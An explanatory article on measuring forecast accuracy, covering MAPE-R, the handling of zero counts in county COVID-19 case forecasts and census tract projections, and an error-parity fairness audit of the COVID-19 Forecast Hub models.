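**1. Test for skewness.** The analyst first divides the largest absolute percentage error by the smallest. A transformation may help if this ratio is above 20 and may not if it is below 2. If the ratio is above 2, the analyst then runs a formal test for skewness. In the eight-county example, the ratio is 160/2 = 80. The ratio is a crude guide because one nearly perfect forecast can make it very large.

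**2. Transform the errors.** Each absolute percentage error x becomes

y = (x^λ − λ) / λ

The power λ (lambda) controls how strongly the formula compresses large errors. If λ is zero, y is the natural logarithm of x. The formula is a modified version of one that the statisticians George Box and David Cox published in 1964. To find λ, the analyst tries values between −2 and 2 and keeps the one that makes this function largest:

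ml(λ) = −(n/2) × ln[((y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (yₙ − ȳ)²) / n] + (λ − 1) × (ln x₁ + … + ln xₙ)

Here ȳ is the average of the transformed errors. The first part of the function favours powers that bring the transformed errors close together. The second part corrects for the effect of λ on their scale. The selected λ is the one most likely to make the distribution symmetrical, though it does not guarantee symmetry. The search fails if any error is exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm.

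**3. Average the transformed errors.** The result, MAPE-T, is not in percent and means little by itself.

**4. Convert the average back to percent.** The original procedure fitted a regression between the raw and transformed errors and used it to translate the average. This was cumbersome, and the results became inconsistent when λ was close to zero. Coleman and Swanson (2007), in *On MAPE-R as a measure of cross-sectional estimation and forecast accuracy*, replaced the regression with a single formula that reverses the transformation:

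MAPE-R = [λ × (MAPE-T + 1)]^(1/λ)

Substituting the definition of y into this formula gives a simpler one:

MAPE-R = [(x₁^λ + … + xₙ^λ) / n]^(1/λ)

To calculate MAPE-R, the analyst raises each error to the power λ, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/λ. If λ is 0.5, errors of 4% and 100% have square roots of 2 and 10. These average 6, so MAPE-R is 36%, compared with a MAPE of 52%. MAPE-R equals the MAPE when λ is 1 and approaches the geometric mean of the errors as λ approaches zero.

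For the eight counties, the search gives a λ of about −0.55 and a MAPE-R of about 5.5%, almost exactly the median. Coleman and Swanson found that the two are close because MAPE-R estimates the median of the distribution that the errors come from. In their simulations it was a far more efficient estimator than the median of the observed errors, meaning it varied less from sample to sample. This helps when the counties represent a wider set of forecasts, but it matters less to an auditor who has data for every county of interest.

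They also warned that the Box–Cox transformation is unstable, and suggested further research on the geometric mean, the measure that Coleman's 2025 paper rejects.

### The test against the 2000 census

Swanson, Tayman and Bryan (2011), in *MAPE-R*, gave the measure its first large test, using the simplified formula. They compared ten-year forecasts for 2000 with the census counts in 2,481 counties, 79% of the national total. The forecasts used data from 1970 to 1990.

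The researchers forecast each county's population with five simple methods. The linear method added the same number of people each decade, and the exponential method applied the same growth rate. The other three held constant either the county's share of the national population, its share of national growth, or the rate at which its population share was changing. For each county, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest of the five forecasts and averaged the other three. This probably removed many of the most extreme exponential forecasts, so their data show relatively mild skewness.

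The MAPE was still 6.21%, or 1.40 times the median of about 4.4%. The largest error was 5,220 times the smallest, and the statistical test confirmed that the errors were skewed. The search gave a power, λ, of 0.272, which transforms errors of 1%, 10% and 100% into 2.7, 5.9 and 11.9, so the largest is about four times the smallest instead of a hundred times. MAPE-R was 4.42%, 29% below the MAPE and close to the median.

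Swanson and colleagues then repeated the exercise for the counties in each of 48 states. Six states had fewer than the eight counties that the skewness test requires, and in seven others the tests showed no need for a transformation. In each of the remaining 35, MAPE-R was lower than the MAPE. The reduction averaged 26% and ranged from 9.2% to 60.6%. It tended to be larger where the errors were more skewed.

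Pennsylvania shows why the conversion back to percent is necessary. Its MAPE was 3.36%, but its average on the transformed scale was 8.83, because λ was only 0.11 and dividing by such a small number inflates every value. Converting that average back to percent gave a MAPE-R of 2.04%.

Swanson and colleagues conclude that MAPE-R represents average error much more meaningfully than the MAPE when there are substantial outliers. They judged it mainly by its closeness to the median, and the ratio of MAPE-R to the median was 0.98, both nationally and on average across the 35 states. The test therefore shows that MAPE-R works as its designers intended, but not that it helps identify better forecasts, because the researchers evaluated only one set of forecasts.

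### A different winner among state projections

An earlier Census Bureau paper, *Evaluating Forecast Error in State Population Projections Using Census 2000 Counts* (2002), did use MAPE-R to compare forecasts. It covers three sets of projections for the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The Bureau produced two of them, using detailed assumptions about births, deaths and migration. Series A, its preferred version, extended past patterns of migration between states, while Series B linked migration to expected changes in employment. The third set extended a straight line through each state's 1990 and 1995 populations.

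The paper used the original regression to calculate MAPE-R. Applying the 2007 formula to its transformed averages gives slightly lower figures in the same rank order.

| Projections | MAPE | Median | MAPE-R, regression | MAPE-R, 2007 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 2.63% | 2.33% | 2.24% | 2.18% |
| Series B | 2.44% | 1.96% | 2.06% | 1.99% |
| Straight line | 2.54% | 1.84% | 2.00% | 1.90% |

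Series B has the lower MAPE, but the straight line has the lower median error and the lower value on both versions of MAPE-R. The District of Columbia, Nevada and Arizona account for the reversal. The straight line's errors there were 11.4%, 8.6% and 8.0%, compared with 7.3%, 7.5% and 6.3% for Series B. Without these three places, the MAPE would be 2.11% for the straight line and 2.15% for Series B.

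The gaps are small, and the paper treats 2.00% and 2.06% as equal. This fits Rayer's finding that the choice of summary measure seldom fundamentally changes the evaluation. But when two methods are nearly tied, a few places can decide which comes first, depending on the summary measure.

### The counties with the worst forecasts

A resident of Nevada could reasonably object to using MAPE-R here. The extra work behind Series B improved the forecasts most in the places that were hardest to forecast, and a robust average barely reflects those gains. In the eight-county example, doubling the largest error from 160% to 320% raises MAPE-R by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The purpose of an audit of public forecasts may well be to find the places that are hardest to forecast.

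Large errors are also concentrated in certain kinds of county. Rayer (2008), in *Population Forecast Errors*, found the largest percentage errors in counties that had been growing or shrinking rapidly, and larger errors in small counties than in most bigger ones. The map of errors shows large ones in fast-growing parts of the South and West, and in counties in the Mountain States, Texas and Appalachia whose populations rose and fell with the energy industry. A summary that gives less weight to large errors therefore gives less weight to these kinds of county. Rayer grouped the counties by their growth before the forecast, so a planner can tell in advance whether a county belongs to a group with large errors.

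Swanson and colleagues reply that a measure of typical error should not be the only criterion, and that analysts can and should examine large errors separately. They also argue that a MAPE inflated by a few counties reinforces the impression that demographers' forecasts are inaccurate. The Census Bureau follows their advice in its state paper, using a statistical cutoff alongside MAPE-R to identify extreme errors. These occur in the District of Columbia for Series A, Nevada for Series B, and Arizona, the District of Columbia and Nevada for the straight line.

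This reply works if the audit publishes both parts. A reader who sees only the MAPE-R of 5.5% for the eight counties can't tell that one forecast was 160% too high. The MAPE is not much better, because a MAPE of 25% could come from one very large error or from eight forecasts that were each off by 25%.

The place with the worst percentage error may also have very few residents. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (Coleman, 2025) gives an example with six areas of between 100 and 100,000 people. In the first set of estimates, the error is 2% in every area. In the second, it is 1% in the five larger areas but 10% in the smallest, which is 10 people instead of 2. In the third, it is 3% in the largest area, 2% in the smallest and 1.7% in the other four. Coleman compares the MAPE with a measure, taken from the theory of dividing up legislative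 seats, that squares each error in people and divides the result by the actual population.

| Estimates | MAPE | Median | Average of squared error / actual value | Total absolute error (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 2.0% | 2.0% | 11.1 | 3,322 |
| Second set | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.9 | 1,670 |
| Third set | 1.97% | 1.7% | 18.2 | 4,124 |

The MAPE ranks the second set last because of eight extra people in the smallest area. The median corrects this, but it also rates the third set above the first, even though the third set's error for the largest area is 1,000 people larger. Coleman's preferred measure puts the second set first and the third set last, as the total absolute error does. Coleman accepts that no measure is ideal for everyone, because evaluators disagree about how much an error in a small area matters.

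An auditor can use the median to tell planners what error to expect in a typical county, and it is easy to explain and check. MAPE-R serves the same purpose when there are too few counties for a stable median but enough to test for skewness. The MAPE is the right average if each percentage point of error does equal harm in every county, because one error of 160% then does as much harm as 32 errors of 5%.

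An auditor can identify the worst forecasts by counting and naming the counties whose errors exceed a fixed limit. Some demographers instead report the 90th percentile, the error that 90% of counties stay below. But in a study of 2,481 counties, the errors in the worst 248 could double without changing that percentile.

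## County COVID-19 forecasts where the true count is zero

The mean, the median and MAPE-R all summarise percentage errors, so none of them can include a county whose actual value is zero, where percentage error is undefined. This rarely affects forecasts of total county population, since even Loving County has residents, but it often affects forecasts of new disease cases, because many small counties go a week without reporting any.

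Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh (2021), in *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence*, had to deal with true counts of zero when they tested COVID-LSTM, a neural network that forecasts weekly COVID-19 cases in U.S. counties. They reported the MAE for all the counties each model covered, but the MAPE for only the 50 most populous.

### Percentage errors near zero

Suppose the forecast for a small county is 3 cases.

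| Actual value | Error in cases | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | undefined |
| 1 | +2 | +200% |
| 2 | +1 | +50% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | −3 | −50% |

If one late test result raises the actual value from 1 to 2, the error falls from 200% to 50%.

Even a very good forecaster will encounter weeks with no cases. If a county averages 3 cases a week and they occur independently, the chance of a week with none is e⁻³, or about 5%. Over the 17 weeks of the COVID-LSTM test, the chance of at least one such week is 58%. A single one makes the MAPE undefined. COVID-19 cases tend to cluster, so the real chance is probably higher. If cases are independent, a constant forecast of 3 has an average absolute percentage error of 57% in weeks with cases, even though 3 is the county's true average.

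### How COVID-LSTM compared with six other models

COVID-LSTM takes the median forecast of ten neural networks. The networks use ten weeks of data on cases, temperatures, and the movements and friendships of Facebook users. The test ran from 31 October 2020 to 20 February 2021 and covered the 48 contiguous states.

Two of the six rival models came from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams for use by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Hub's baseline repeats the latest week's count, and its ensemble takes the median of the submitted forecasts. The other four came from universities and technology companies.

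These are the MAEs, in cases per county per week:

| Model | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 810.9 | 1,235.1 | 1,531.4 | 1,706.2 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 457.8 | 711.1 | 962.0 | 1,307.3 |
| Google Harvard-CPF | 136.1 | 200.9 | 259.9 | 321.3 |
| FAIR-NRAR | 98.3 | 157.0 | 192.1 | 213.1 |
| Hub baseline | 91.1 | 139.6 | 180.1 | 214.6 |
| Hub ensemble | 78.8 | 121.9 | 155.4 | 183.3 |
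| COVID-LSTM | 87.3 | 111.0 | 121.5 | 133.2 |

And these are the MAPEs for the 50 most populous counties:

| Model | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 24.3% | 38.0% | 49.4% | 47.3% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 24.9% | 38.2% | 53.9% | 62.7% |
| Google Harvard-CPF | 29.0% | 49.1% | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| FAIR-NRAR | 21.9% | 42.4% | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| Hub baseline | 23.3% | 37.6% | 51.1% | 51.4% |
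| Hub ensemble | 19.7% | 32.3% | 43.0% | 43.3% |
| COVID-LSTM | 22.1% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |

In both tables, the ensemble ranks first at one week and COVID-LSTM ranks first at two, three and four weeks. The rest of the ranking changes a lot. CMU-TimeSeries has the worst MAE at every horizon but the third-best MAPE at three and four weeks. Google Harvard-CPF is fifth of the seven by MAE and last by MAPE.

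Much of this reshuffling probably comes from differences in which counties the models covered, rather than from the use of percentages. CMU-TimeSeries published forecasts for only 199 counties and UMass-MechBayes for 485 to 490, presumably mostly large ones with many cases. Each model's MAE is an average over the counties it covered, so these two models have high MAEs partly because they left out the small counties.

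To see how strong this effect can be, suppose there are 200 large counties with 5,000 cases a week and 2,900 small ones with 100. One forecaster covers only the large counties and is off by 15%, or 750 cases, in each. Another covers all 3,100 and is off by 30% in the large counties and 50% in the small ones. The second forecaster's MAE is 144 cases, less than a fifth of the first's, even though its errors are twice as large in every county they both cover.

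If CMU-TimeSeries and UMass-MechBayes are excluded, the two tables rank the other five models identically at two and three weeks. At four weeks, only FAIR-NRAR and the baseline swap places, and their MAEs are 1.5 cases apart. At one week, FAIR-NRAR moves from fourth to second. The tables differ in both the error measure and the choice of counties, so it's impossible to tell which caused these remaining changes. An MAE for the 50 most populous counties would have shown which one did.

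COVID-LSTM was the first model to beat the ensemble on average at any horizon, according to Lucas and colleagues. Their result comes from a single winter, before vaccines were widely available. Wang, Ngo and colleagues later wrote, in *Integrating spatiotemporal features in LSTM for spatially informed COVID-19 hospitalization forecasting*, that most models for forecasting hospitalizations struggled during surges of new variants. That study shares two authors with the COVID-LSTM paper. In *Fine-grained forecasting of COVID-19 trends at the county level*, Song, Clemente and colleagues (2025) still described reliable forecasting as a challenge.

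### What the results show about rural counties

The MAPE table does not measure accuracy in rural counties. The 50 most populous counties, where COVID-LSTM's one-week MAPE was about 22%, would have only 1.6% of the weight in a national MAPE. The national figure would have been about 30% if the model's MAPE in the other 3,050 or so counties had been 30%, and about 79% if it had been 80%. The published 22% is compatible with either. It is probably lower than the rural figure, since percentage errors tend to rise as counts get smaller.

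The MAE table does include rural counties, but they have little influence on it. At four weeks, COVID-LSTM's average error was 50 cases per county lower than the ensemble's. In a county where the ensemble was off by 10 cases, no model could have improved on it by more than 10, so counties with many cases must account for most of the gain. Neither table shows which model a health officer in a county with five cases a week should have used. Lucas and colleagues published their code and raw results, so other researchers can score the small counties separately.

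COVID-LSTM's lead may not have extended to the smallest counties. Its developers removed weeks with no reported cases from the training data because they saw them as noise from inconsistent reporting. Each training example contained ten weeks of data, so removing one week could eliminate ten examples. The model therefore learned less from counties that often reported no cases.

Some of the zeros were wrong. In the data that Lucas and colleagues used, 23 counties in Utah had no cases from April 2020 through July 2021, including three with more than 100,000 residents. The Hub's baseline, which repeats the last count, would forecast zero for these counties and have an MAE of zero. A forecast of 500 cases would have an error of 500, though it may have been much closer to the true count.

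Reporting delays also affected the actual values. When Lucas and colleagues scored COVID-LSTM against a seven-day rolling average instead of the raw counts, its one-week MAE fell from 87.3 to 62.6. That drop is almost three times the one-week gap between COVID-LSTM and the ensemble, but Lucas and colleagues did not rescore the ensemble against the rolling average.

### Census tracts with an empty age group

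Demographers run into zeros when they divide small populations by age and sex. Baker, Swanson and Tayman (2021), in *The Accuracy of Hamilton–Perry Population Projections for Census Tracts*, tested projections for census tracts, which are subdivisions of counties. The Hamilton–Perry method projects most age groups with a ratio from the two latest censuses:

projected number aged 10–14 in 2010 = number aged 0–4 in 2000 × (number aged 10–14 in 2000 / number aged 0–4 in 1990)

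Suppose a tract had 40 boys aged 0–4 in 1990, and in 2000 it had 50 aged 10–14 and 60 aged 0–4. The projection for boys aged 10–14 in 2010 is 60 × 50/40 = 75. If the tract had no boys aged 0–4 in 1990, the ratio of the 2000 count to the 1990 count is undefined and there is no projection.

Baker and colleagues began with 73,607 tracts and removed every tract with a zero in any age and sex group in 1990, 2000 or 2010. With 36 groups and three censuses, each tract had 108 counts, and a zero in any of them excluded it. This removed 8,386 tracts (11.4%) and left 65,221. They explain that they did this largely because the method's ratios cannot handle zeros. But a zero in 2010 does not prevent a projection for that year. It only makes the percentage error undefined, and removing tracts for this reason selects them by their outcome, which can bias the results.

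The excluded tracts probably include many small ones, as well as prisons, military bases and retirement communities, where some age groups may be empty. The paper describes the test as nationwide, but the results apply to tracts with at least one person in every group. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the zeros as a caveat and suggest that analysts who know an area well could adjust the projections for these tracts by hand.

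Very small counts remained in the test after the zeros were removed. In a tract with one man aged 85 or over, a projection of 3 for that group would be 200% too high. Men aged 85 and over had the highest MAPE of any group, at 50.7%, compared with a MAPE-R of 26.9%. For all males, the MAPE was 20.8% and the MAPE-R was 8.4%. Baker and colleagues attribute the high MAPEs to extreme errors in fewer than 1% of the tracts.

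### Remedies and their costs

Despite these problems, the MAPE is still the most widely used way to put errors of different sizes on one scale, according to Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios, in *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling*. Forecasters have several ways of keeping it, or something like it, when the data contain zeros. Here is how they treat three forecasts for small counties:

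| Remedy | Forecast 3, actual 0 | Forecast 300, actual 0 | Forecast 3, actual 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | undefined | undefined | 200% |
| Drop zeros | left out | left out | 200% |
| Test only large counties | left out | left out | left out |
| Divide by at least 10 | 30% | 3,000% | 20% |
| Add 1 to forecast and actual value | 300% | 30,000% | 100% |
| Symmetric percentage error (sMAPE) | 200% | 200% | 100% |
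| Pool errors before dividing | adds 3 cases to the total error | adds 300 cases | adds 2 cases |

Some forecasting software automatically drops cases where the actual value is zero. The forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa objects that this amounts to not caring what the forecast was in those cases, although forecasts of 100 and 1,000 may have very different consequences. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) also notes that the average of the remaining errors does not reflect a forecast's true errors. Other software keeps the zeros. According to its documentation, sktime's *mean absolute percentage error* function returns a large value instead of infinity when the divisor is close to zero. One such value can dominate the average.

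**Setting a minimum count.** An auditor can leave out every county with fewer than, say, 10 cases. This also removes the 200% errors that come from a single case, but it excludes more places than dropping zeros does. Another option is to keep every county and divide by 10 whenever the actual value is lower:

error with a minimum divisor = |F − A| / max(A, 10)

If the true count is below a set minimum, such as 10, the error can be divided by that minimum instead. When the true count is 0, a forecast of 300 then has a larger error than a forecast of 3. But all true counts below the minimum have the same divisor, so the measure reflects the error in cases rather than the error relative to the true count. The choice of minimum is also arbitrary. With a minimum of 1 instead of 10, a forecast of 3 against a true count of 0 has an error of 300% instead of 30%.

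Restricting the test to large places, as in the COVID-LSTM study, keeps the ordinary percentage error and makes it more stable, but the conclusion then applies only to those places. An auditor who uses this remedy should state how many places were left out and what share of the population lives there.

Adding 1 to both the forecast and the actual count leaves the error in cases unchanged and ensures that the divisor is never zero. This has a negligible effect on the percentage error in a county with 1,000 cases but a large one in a county with a single case. The measure is no longer scale-free, and its results for small counties depend on the constant chosen. The same is true when forecasters add 1 before taking logarithms.

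**Symmetric percentage error.** This is the measure that divides the error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. In its 0 to 200% form, the sMAPE is the average over all places of

200% × |F − A| / (F + A)

When the actual value is 0, the sMAPE of any positive forecast F is 200% × F/F = 200%, so forecasts of 3 and 300 get the same error. The error is also 200% when the forecast is 0, whether the actual count is 1 or 10,000. If the forecast and the actual value are both 0, the formula gives 0/0 and is undefined, even though the forecast was perfect.

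The name sMAPE also covers several formulas. The *SMAPE* documentation for the permetrics software package lists four variants, and R-bloggers' *Errors on percentage errors* describes one that runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 200%. An sMAPE of 0.5 could therefore mean 0.5% or 50%.

Researchers have tried to repair the sMAPE. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) changes the divisor, using a constant of 0.1, because its data contain values close to zero. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) gives the formula for one such version:

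200% × |F − A| / max(F + A + 0.1, 0.6)

This change helps little with case counts. If the forecast and the actual value are both 0, the error is now 0, as it should be. But when the actual value is 0, a forecast of 3 has an error of 193.5% and a forecast of 300 has an error of 199.9%, so the two errors are still almost the same.

The forecasting journal *Foresight* ran a special feature on the sMAPE in 2025, including Slawek Smyl's proposal for a "sparse-proof" version. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, concludes that the measure is either unnecessary or dangerous and that forecasters should not use it. This conclusion seems right for weekly cases in small counties.

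The pooled percentage error divides the total absolute error by the total actual count, so it is undefined only if every actual value is zero. *Advantages of the MAD/Mean ratio over the MAPE* (Kolassa and Schütz, 2007) recommends an equivalent measure for products that sell only occasionally. If an auditor pools over all counties, the largest ones dominate, as they do in the MAE. The auditor can instead pool over weeks within each county and then average the results, which gives every county the same weight.

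Suppose a county has 0, 1, 4, 0 and 5 cases over five weeks and the forecast is always 2. The absolute errors are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The errors and the cases both add up to 10, so the pooled error is 100%. Averaging the percentage errors for only the three nonzero weeks would give 70%. The pooled error still cannot be calculated for counties with no cases in the whole period, such as the 23 in Utah.

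*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* proposed dividing a forecast's error by the error of a simple benchmark forecast, which also avoids dividing by the actual value.

### How the remedy changes the best forecast

*How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact* (Kolassa, 2023) points out that the treatment of zeros also affects which forecast a team should submit. Suppose a county is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 cases next week. The average is 2.5, but the forecast with the lowest expected error depends on how zeros are treated.

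| Remedy | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Drop zeros | 2 |
| Divide by at least 10 | anything from 2 to 3 |
| Add 1 to forecast and actual value | 1 |
| sMAPE | 3 |
| Pool errors before dividing | anything from 2 to 3 |

In a county where more than half of weeks have no cases, always forecasting zero gives a lower expected sMAPE than any positive forecast, provided a correct forecast of zero counts as an error of 0. If p is the share of weeks with no cases, any positive forecast has an expected error of at least 200% × p, because it scores 200% in each of those weeks. Always forecasting zero has an expected error of 200% × (1 − p), which is lower when p is more than a half. A team could therefore get the best expected score for such a county without ever warning of an outbreak.

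Pooling absolute errors has the same weakness, since forecasting the median minimises them, and the median in such a county is zero. For data with many zeros, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* recommends squared errors, which are minimised by forecasting the average instead. However, squaring gives the largest counties even more influence over the result.

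## A fairness audit of COVID-19 forecasts using percentage error

Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, audited the Forecast Hub to see whether its forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases were equally accurate for U.S. counties with different racial make-ups. They chose percentage error because county populations differ so much, and they, too, set a minimum count, leaving out every county-week (one county in one week) with fewer than 100 new cases.

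### What error parity requires

Most research on fairness in machine learning deals with classification, where a system chooses from a fixed set of answers, such as granting or refusing a loan. An auditor can count how often the system is wrong for each group. Forecasts of case counts are almost never exactly right, so the auditor has to compare the sizes and directions of the errors instead.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris call a set of forecasts fair if it meets error parity, which requires the errors to have the same distribution in every group. This is stricter than requiring equal average errors. If the errors are −10% and +10% in one group and −50% and +50% in another, both groups have a mean error of zero, but the distributions are different.

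Researchers still use the term "error parity" in several ways. In *FairMT*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) note that no measure of group fairness for numerical predictions is universally adopted, and they define error parity as similar mean absolute errors. Under their definition, forecasts that are always 10 cases too high in one group and always 10 too low in another are fair. In *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) keep the stricter meaning and treat significantly different error distributions as unfair. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes a software tool for classification, also called "error-parity", that gives each group its own acceptance threshold so that the error rates are equal.

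*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) applies another standard, under which the predictions themselves must have the same distribution in every group. This standard makes little sense for an epidemic, because perfect forecasts would fail it if one group of counties had twice as many cases as another.

### How the tests work

Gursoy and Kakadiaris start with the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether sets of numbers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. For any error x, such as −20%, each group has some share of its errors at or below x. If the groups have the same distribution, these shares should be close for every x. The test squares the gap between them and gives it more weight near the ends of the distribution:

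contribution at x = (share in one group − share in the other)² / [H × (1 − H)]

Here H is the share of all errors at or below x. At the median H is 0.5, so the divisor is 0.25. Where H is 0.01 the divisor is 0.0099, so a gap of the same size counts about 25 times as much. The test averages the contributions and compares the result with what would be expected by chance if the distributions were the same. The better-known Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the largest gap and is less sensitive to differences at the ends.

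The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference between the groups. Gursoy and Kakadiaris reject parity when the p-value is below 0.01 and otherwise call the system fair. The test can miss a large difference when there are few forecasts, so an unfair system may be called fair, and with tens of thousands of forecasts it can detect differences too small to matter.

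The Anderson–Darling test does not show how the groups differ, so Gursoy and Kakadiaris also compare four statistics of the errors. In the formulas, r is an error, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation.

| Statistic | Formula | Meaning of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of r | forecasts run higher |
| Variance | average of (r − μ)² | errors vary more |
| Skewness | average of ((r − μ)/σ)³ | the extreme errors are more often too high than too low |
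| Kurtosis | average of ((r − μ)/σ)⁴, minus 3 | more extreme errors in either direction |

Subtracting 3 gives the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, a kurtosis of zero.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris compare the groups on each statistic with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels at random 100,000 times and recalculates the difference between the groups each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Suppose two White counties have errors of −20% and −10%, and two Non-White counties have errors of 0% and +10%. The means are −15% and +5%, which are 20 points apart. The White label can go to two of the four counties in six ways, two of which produce a difference of 20 points, so the p-value is 2/6, or 33%. With five counties in each group there are 252 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%.

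The permutation test does not assume that the distributions have a particular shape. Standard tests for comparing means assume that the errors are normally distributed or that the groups' distributions have the same shape, and forecast errors often violate both assumptions.

### The forecasts and the counties

The forecasts cover 2021. Gursoy and Kakadiaris excluded every model with fewer than 150,000 forecasts, which left the Forecast Hub ensemble and models from four teams: Columbia University, Facebook, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the University of Virginia. The actual values came from the New York Times, which compiled reports from states, counties and health departments.

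Slightly less than 60% of the U.S. population is non-Hispanic White. Gursoy and Kakadiaris labelled the 2,494 counties above the national share White and the other 648 Non-White. These labels are crude, because a county that is 58% non-Hispanic White counts as Non-White, while one that is 61% gets the same label as one that is 95%. Gursoy and Kakadiaris acknowledge that the labels are open to debate. The audit also compares places rather than people, because everyone in a county gets the same forecast.

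The researchers give two reasons for leaving out county-weeks with fewer than 100 new cases. Governments sometimes revised their cumulative totals downward, which made the number of new cases negative, and very small counties might have skewed the analysis.

The filter removed most of the data. The ensemble had 163,384 forecasts, one for each of 3,142 counties in each of 52 weeks. After filtering, each model had at least 44,000 left, about 27% of that number. White counties make up 79% of all counties but 76% of the remaining forecasts. If 44,000 forecasts remained, the filter kept about 26% of the county-weeks in White counties and 31% in Non-White counties.

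A minimum of 100 cases is a much larger share of the population in a small county than in a large one. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a fifth of counties have fewer than about 8,900 residents. In a county of that size, 100 new cases in a week is 1.1% of the population, which only a severe outbreak would produce. In a county of a million people, it is 0.01%. The filter therefore kept large counties in almost every week but small counties only in their worst weeks.

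### What the audit found

The Anderson–Darling test rejected error parity for all five models. In this table, W stands for White counties and N for Non-White counties.

| Model | MAPE, all counties | Mean error, W | Mean error, N | Standard deviation, W | Standard deviation, N | Kurtosis, W | Kurtosis, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 31% | −9% | −6% | 40% | 46% | 86 | 25 |
| Facebook | 41% | −30% | −16% | 39% | 46% | 4 | 11 |
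| Johns Hopkins | 36% | 0% | +6% | 59% | 112% | 940 | 1,550 |
| Virginia | 35% | 0% | +3% | 55% | 66% | 122 | 286 |
| Ensemble | 26% | −10% | −6% | 33% | 36% | 6 | 13 |

The mean error is significantly lower in White counties for every model. The ensemble's forecasts were on average 10% too low there and 6% too low in Non-White counties. Gursoy and Kakadiaris point out that forecasts that are too low could hurt White counties, which might receive fewer health resources, or help them, because they might face less strict restrictions.

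The errors vary more in Non-White counties, significantly so for every model except Virginia's. Combining the mean and the standard deviation gives the root mean square percentage error:

root mean square percentage error = √(mean² + standard deviation²)

The ensemble's overall percentage error is 34.5% in White counties and 36.5% in Non-White counties. The Columbia, Johns Hopkins and Virginia models also have larger errors in Non-White counties, while Facebook's model has an error of about 49% in both groups. An auditor who compared the forecasts' bias would conclude that White counties got the worse forecasts, but one who compared the overall size of the errors would usually conclude that Non-White counties did.

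Both differences are small for the ensemble. If its errors were normally distributed, a forecast picked at random from the White counties would have a lower error than one from the Non-White counties about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Gursoy and Kakadiaris say the differences in variance are rather small for most models and may be inconsequential.

The kurtosis of the Johns Hopkins model's errors is extreme, at 940 in White counties and 1,550 in Non-White counties. Among roughly 10,600 forecasts whose errors have a standard deviation of 112%, a single forecast that was 7,100% too high would be enough to give a kurtosis of about 1,550, and would account for more than a third of the variance. Shuffling the labels can move such a forecast from one group to the other and reverse the difference. This helps explain why the permutation tests found no significant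 difference in kurtosis for any model, even at a threshold of 0.05.

A few very high forecasts also raise the ensemble's mean errors. Of its forecasts, 0.40% for White counties and 0.99% for Non-White counties were more than double the actual value. Their average errors were 149% and 156%, so they added about 0.6 and 1.5 points to the two means. The difference between these additions accounts for almost a quarter of the 4-point gap between the groups.

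### Forecasts of zero

The ensemble's errors in White counties also include a cluster at −100%, from forecasts of zero or nearly zero cases for county-weeks that had at least 100. Gursoy and Kakadiaris suggest that this cluster accounts for a considerable part of the underprediction in those counties.

These zero forecasts are odd because the ensemble takes the median of the submitted forecasts, and that median can be zero only if about half the teams forecast zero for a county with a substantial outbreak.

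One possible cause is a mismatch between two sets of case counts. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the Hub checked case forecasts against data from Johns Hopkins University and encouraged teams to build their models on the same data. Gursoy and Kakadiaris used counts from the New York Times. Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists gaps in the Johns Hopkins data in *JHU Cases and Deaths*. The data had no county-level cases for Rhode Island as of June 2020 and combined some Utah counties into health districts. That grouping may also be why 23 Utah counties had no cases in the data used to test COVID-LSTM.

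A team forecasting the Johns Hopkins counts would be right to predict zero for such a county. If the New York Times listed 500 cases there, the forecast would have an error of −100% in the audit. This explanation is a guess, but the Hub stores both sets of counts, so a researcher could check it.

A small share of zeros would be enough to produce the whole gap between the groups. If the other forecasts for White counties had a mean error of −6%, the same as in Non-White counties, replacing 4.3% of them with zeros would lower the mean to −10%. That is about 1,400 forecasts, or 27 counties with a forecast of zero in every week of the year. Rhode Island has only five counties, and many Utah counties are too small to reach 100 cases in most weeks, so zeros in these two states could explain part of the difference but probably not all of it.

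### How a minimum count makes good forecasts look too low

The filter can also make forecasts look too low. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that a good forecaster looks bad when people judge forecasts only after extreme events. Someone who always predicts disaster then looks better, which gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

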